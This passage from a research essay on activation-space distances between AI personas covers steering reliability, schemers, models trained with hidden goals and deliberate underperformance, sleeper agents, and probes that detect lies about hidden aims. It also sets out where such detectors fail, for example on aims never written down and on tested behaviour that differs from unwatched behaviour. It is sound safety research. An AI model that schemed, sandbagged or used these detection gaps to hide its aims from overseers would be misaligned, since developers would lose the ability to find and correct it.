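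| Answers | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Each value is the correlation with distance along the curve fitted to the model's probabilities. Steering along the activation curve moved the model's answer through neighbouring days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. These answers have a known order and vary in only one respect, but characters differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows in advance what shape they should form.

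Vectors from natural activations can also differ greatly and still steer about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors*, a thesis on Llama-2-7B-Chat, covers 36 multiple-choice datasets for behaviours such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven prompt formats for extracting each vector. Cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format consistently produced better steering. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence of different behaviour, even when both vectors come from real prompts. However, the formats often affected different questions, and for some pairs of formats, the effects across questions were negatively correlated.

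### When steering is unreliable

In the same experiments, steering moved about a third of individual answers in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Two geometric properties helped predict which behaviours would be hard to steer.

One is how well the individual examples agree on a direction. Each training example gives a difference between the activation with an answer that shows the behaviour and the activation with one that doesn't. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and

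agreement = average cosine between each difference and the steering vector

Suppose one behaviour has the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both average to the steering vector (1, 0), but the agreement is 0.995 for the first and 0.32 for the second. The distance between these averages would be zero, although the vector describes individual examples of the second behaviour poorly.

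The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the gap between their means divided by their typical spread. Behaviours with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer answers that steering moved the wrong way.

High agreement between the differences doesn't guarantee reliable steering. Adding explicit instructions to the extraction prompts made the differences agree more closely but didn't make steering more reliable, perhaps because the examples then had the instruction's effect in common. The results also come from one older model choosing between two answers, so agreement may be worse at predicting how reliably a vector changes a character's open-ended writing.

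### Dose as a distance

We could also define the distance from one character to another as the smallest dose that makes the first behave like the second. This is close to the idea that characters are near each other if the model moves easily between them. In the ratings from Feng and colleagues, carelessness reaches 50 at a dose of 0.58 and nervousness at 1.09, if we interpolate linearly between the tested doses. Self-interest doesn't reach 50 even at a dose of 2. By this measure, the careless character is nearest to the default and the self-interested one is furthest away.

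These doses are multiples of vectors that may differ in length, so a fair comparison would multiply each dose by its vector's length. Scores also depend on the layer. At a dose of 1, "careless" scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, and a different one could change the ranking.

The steering dose needed to turn one character into another can differ from the dose needed to reverse the change. Suppose the reviewer is at 0 on a line, the saboteur is at 10, and the model starts to sabotage code at 3. Turning the reviewer into a saboteur takes a push of 3, but turning the saboteur back takes a push of 7. This difference is useful to a developer who wants to know how easily the Assistant could turn into another character. But it means the doses can't be used as distances in methods that require the same distance in both directions, including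 the standard ways of drawing a map of characters.

Large doses can also degrade the text before the character changes. The thesis on unreliable steering cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which strong steering made open-ended answers worse, possibly because it pushed activations outside the range that later layers were trained to handle. If the answers become incoherent at a dose of 3 and the model still hasn't become self-interested, the experiment shows only that this vector doesn't produce the character at a usable dose. Another vector or a curved path might reach the character sooner.

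## Characters that act alike but have different aims

A model that aims to help its users and a model that behaves well only to protect some other aim may give the same answers in every test. If they do, researchers can't use behaviour to check whether activation distance distinguishes the two. They need models whose hidden aims they already know, usually because they trained those aims in. In such models, activation classifiers can often distinguish a lie about the hidden aim from an honest denial. Nobody seems to have shown that a plain distance between characters can do the same.

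Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a training-gamer if it understands how its developers are training it and aims for high reward. A schemer does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's personal estimate was that a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods would have about a 25% chance of being a schemer.

### Why agreement with behaviour isn't enough

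Suppose three code reviewers all write good reviews. P is dry and wants the code to be secure. Q wants the same but is chatty. S writes exactly what P would write, but is waiting for a chance to plant a flaw in one particular company's software. On ordinary reviews, the behavioural distance is 0 between P and S and perhaps 0.3 between P and Q. A measure that agrees perfectly with this behaviour will therefore also put S at distance 0 from P, despite their different aims. Choosing the layer or formula that best matches ordinary behaviour could make the measure worse at detecting S.

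A large distance between P and S wouldn't show that their aims differ either, since two honest copies of a model can also have different activations. A useful test needs a situation where the aims lead to different actions, such as a review for that company which nobody will check. Researchers could measure distances only on ordinary reviews, then see whether those distances predict what each reviewer does in the unchecked one. For comparison, they would need copies trained for just as long on harmless aims.

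A model that was really scheming would behave well whenever it recognised a test, so researchers might never see it act differently from a model that wasn't. This is why they train models to have a hidden aim, so that they know what the aim is.

### Models with known hidden aims

In 2025, a team at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and studied how auditors could find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's techniques, having the model write the user's next message instead of the Assistant's reply. A model trained to hide something when writing as the Assistant may reveal it when writing as another speaker.

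AuditBench extends this work to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Among document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among the chat-trained models, its average success was about 34% with or without these tools. So how easily activations reveal an aim seems to depend on how the model acquired it.

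A distance could also separate these models by detecting traces of their training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared the activations of fine-tuned and original models on 10,000 unrelated web passages and translated the average differences into words. When they used documents to train in a harmless quirk about baking cakes, some of these words were related to the quirk. A schemer that arose in ordinary training might carry no such trace.

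These models also may not have the aims their trainers intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that fine-tuning shapes what a model does, but not necessarily what it believes. A model taught to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned to do so by reflex, without intending to mislead them.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to rule out such reflexes in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny having it, and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief. One kind of model believed that the user was female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. On new tasks like this one, the models based on Qwen 3.5 27B applied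 the belief 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B applied it 78% of the time. These results are hard to explain as memorised denials.

Lie detectors that worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these trained models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
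| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but the cut-off chosen on ordinary chat no longer separates them. A fixed threshold for "near the deceptive character" could fail in the same way.

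The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the same secret about the user's gender came from a system prompt, so the fine-tuning probably caused its drop in accuracy, not the subject of the lie. Prompted characters may therefore be poor substitutes for trained ones when researchers test a distance measure.

### The same denial, true in one model and false in another

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned models that behave almost identically. Both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one is lying, and a reader can't tell which from the text. A probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995.

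The team trained its probes on about 163,000 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the assistant has said something false, then applied them to eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and only 0.63 on the last, which deliberately underperforms at mathematics. That rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The team suspects that without an example, the model may not believe it has the goal.

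This is good evidence that activations can contain information about a hidden aim that the wording of an answer doesn't reveal. But the models' behaviour differed more than their wording did. The team also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This comparison had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, while a probe built as a small transformer, which reads several layers and tokens at once, had 0.908. So the activations added little here beyond the output probabilities. The team also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, and then removed that reasoning, so aims that a model never writes down may be harder to detect.

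The probes learned from labelled examples. An ordinary distance uses no labels, so it may do much worse, as cosine similarity did in Sun and colleagues' test of personas. The probes also detect false statements rather than aims. While S writes accurate reviews and nobody asks about its plans, it makes no false statements for them to detect.

In one of the eight models, the probe's results depended on which character was active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to behave like the original model with free users. It denied having this goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers as lies, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier character "believes" it has no hidden goal. Their training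 also forced that character to stay close to the original model, which explains some of the contrast. Still, a developer who measured only the free-tier character would have missed the enterprise one, although both were in the same weights.

An earlier experiment did separate harmful from harmless behaviour before the model wrote anything. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt indicates one year and harmfully when it indicates another. They built a direction from contrasting prompts about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projections onto this direction at the last input token identified the harmful cases with an AUC above 0.99. But the trigger was already in the prompt, so the experiment detected that the model was about to misbehave, which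 is easier than detecting a dormant aim when the trigger is absent.

### Persona coordinates for detecting deception

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for deception in other settings using vectors from characters that a model had played. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Each character had two versions of its instructions and answered ten questions about omitting information, such as what to include in a project handoff when past decisions look bad. They averaged the layer-14 activations over the response tokens, then subtracted the mean of all the characters.

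They used the resulting vectors in three ways:

1. They scored a new response by its projection onto the mean deceptive vector minus the mean honest one.
2. They scored it by its projection onto the first principal component of the character vectors, which they computed without using the labels.
3. They reduced each response to its projections onto the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers.

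They did the same for sycophancy, with five flattering characters and five critical ones, and tested on five datasets for each behaviour. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default Assistant close to the honest group. The first two methods gave useful scores on the new datasets without training on them. Probes using three components usually transferred better from one dataset to another than probes using the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred badly, but performance sometimes fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. A combined set of harmful and harmless characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

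Directions built from a few played characters therefore seem less tied to one dataset. The clean separation is weaker evidence, since the team chose characters that differed mainly in how much they disclose, and the questions were about what the speaker would reveal. A cover-up operator who explains which facts to hide is being open with the person who asked, so the direction may partly represent approval of concealment. The main results come from one small model, with some support from Llama 3-8B, and none of the datasets includes a character that behaves well to protect a hidden aim.

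### Playing a deceiver

The deception datasets rely heavily on role-play and instructions to lie, so it is hard to say what the probes detect. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays an agent guarding a secret facility and lies to the president about a breach. Gemini's reply describes the agent's rigid posture and unwavering expression, as a novelist might. The model seems to treat the prompt as fiction, in which case it isn't trying to make the real user believe anything false.

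A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, so its false answers about its identity might be sincere. By contrast, models playing characters in the first kind of test almost always returned to their own identity when told to stop role-playing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mostly on conversations with answers that the tested model hadn't written, yet the probes worked on denials of goals that had been trained into the model. This suggests that scripted and trained lies have something in common, possibly a representation that a statement is false. That representation could be present whether the model is lying or writing a liar's lines.

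Researchers could separate these possibilities by using the same false sentence in three settings: a novel the user requested, a lie the model was instructed to tell, and a lie that protects an aim the model learned in training. A direction that represents deceiving the user should give a low reading for the novel and a high reading for the lie that protects the aim. If the novel and the instructed lie give similar readings, the direction probably represents the portrayal of deception or the falsehood of the sentence.

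### Is one kind of character closer to the pretrained model?

If a schemer's activations were nearer to the pretrained model's than an honest assistant's were, that would not by itself show that training is more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith discusses a related argument about which aim is "nearest", but defines nearness by the change that gradient descent will actually make. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the training score.

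The argument for expecting schemers is that many different aims could motivate scheming, so one of them is probably close to whatever aim the model already has. A model whose aim is to get gold coins during its current task might become a schemer if training removed the time limit. But training also rewards the intended goal, so the model may already be close to that. If its aim is to get round gold things, training only has to narrow that aim to coins. Each small step of gradient descent also has to improve the reward, and a model that is only partway to being a schemer may get no extra reward. Carlsmith considers this last objection relatively strong, though not conclusive.

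Activation distance does measure the necessary change in one simple case. Suppose training can only adjust a vector δ, initially zero, which the model adds to its activations at one layer. Changing the average activation from a to c then requires δ = c − a, and the length of δ is the distance between a and c.

There is also a reason to expect training to spread between similar activations. If a layer computes Wh from an activation h, one training step on that example changes W by −ηghᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For another activation h′, the output then changes by

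−ηg(h · h′)

The second context changes more when the dot product is larger. This fits the moderate correlations that Zhao and colleagues found between distance and how far training spreads.

The same distance in activations can require very different changes to the weights. If weights W turn an input h into the output Wh, moving that output by a distance d requires changing W by at least d/|h|. If d is 5, the smallest change is 0.5 when h has length 10, but 5 when h has length 1. The training method matters too. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that when the same behaviour was installed, models trained on preferences between replies stayed closer to the original in their knowledge and ordinary output than models trained to imitate replies.

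The training data may also favor neither character. Under the persona selection model, each example raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply. Suppose that an honest assistant starts with 99 times the weight of a schemer, and both are equally likely to give every reply in the training data. The ratio would still be 99 to 1 after a million examples. It depends on how much weight pretraining gave each character, not on the distance between their activations, and a rare character can have activations close to those of a common one. A schemer might also develop during training without any counterpart in the pretraining text, in which case this calculation wouldn't apply.

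Even the distance from "the pretrained model" is ambiguous, because a pretrained model can write in the voice of many different speakers. If half of them are at −1 along some direction and half are at +1, their average is 0, which matches none of them. Movement towards the pretrained model is also weak evidence about character, since Drake and Eberstadt found it both after training on secure code and after training on insecure code.

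A direct test would first measure the original model's distance to several characters, then train many copies of the model on data that fits all of those characters equally well. It would then put each copy in situations where the characters would act differently, to see which one the copy had become. If more copies became the nearer characters, even after accounting for how readily the original model plays each one, activation distance would be evidence about which character training produces.
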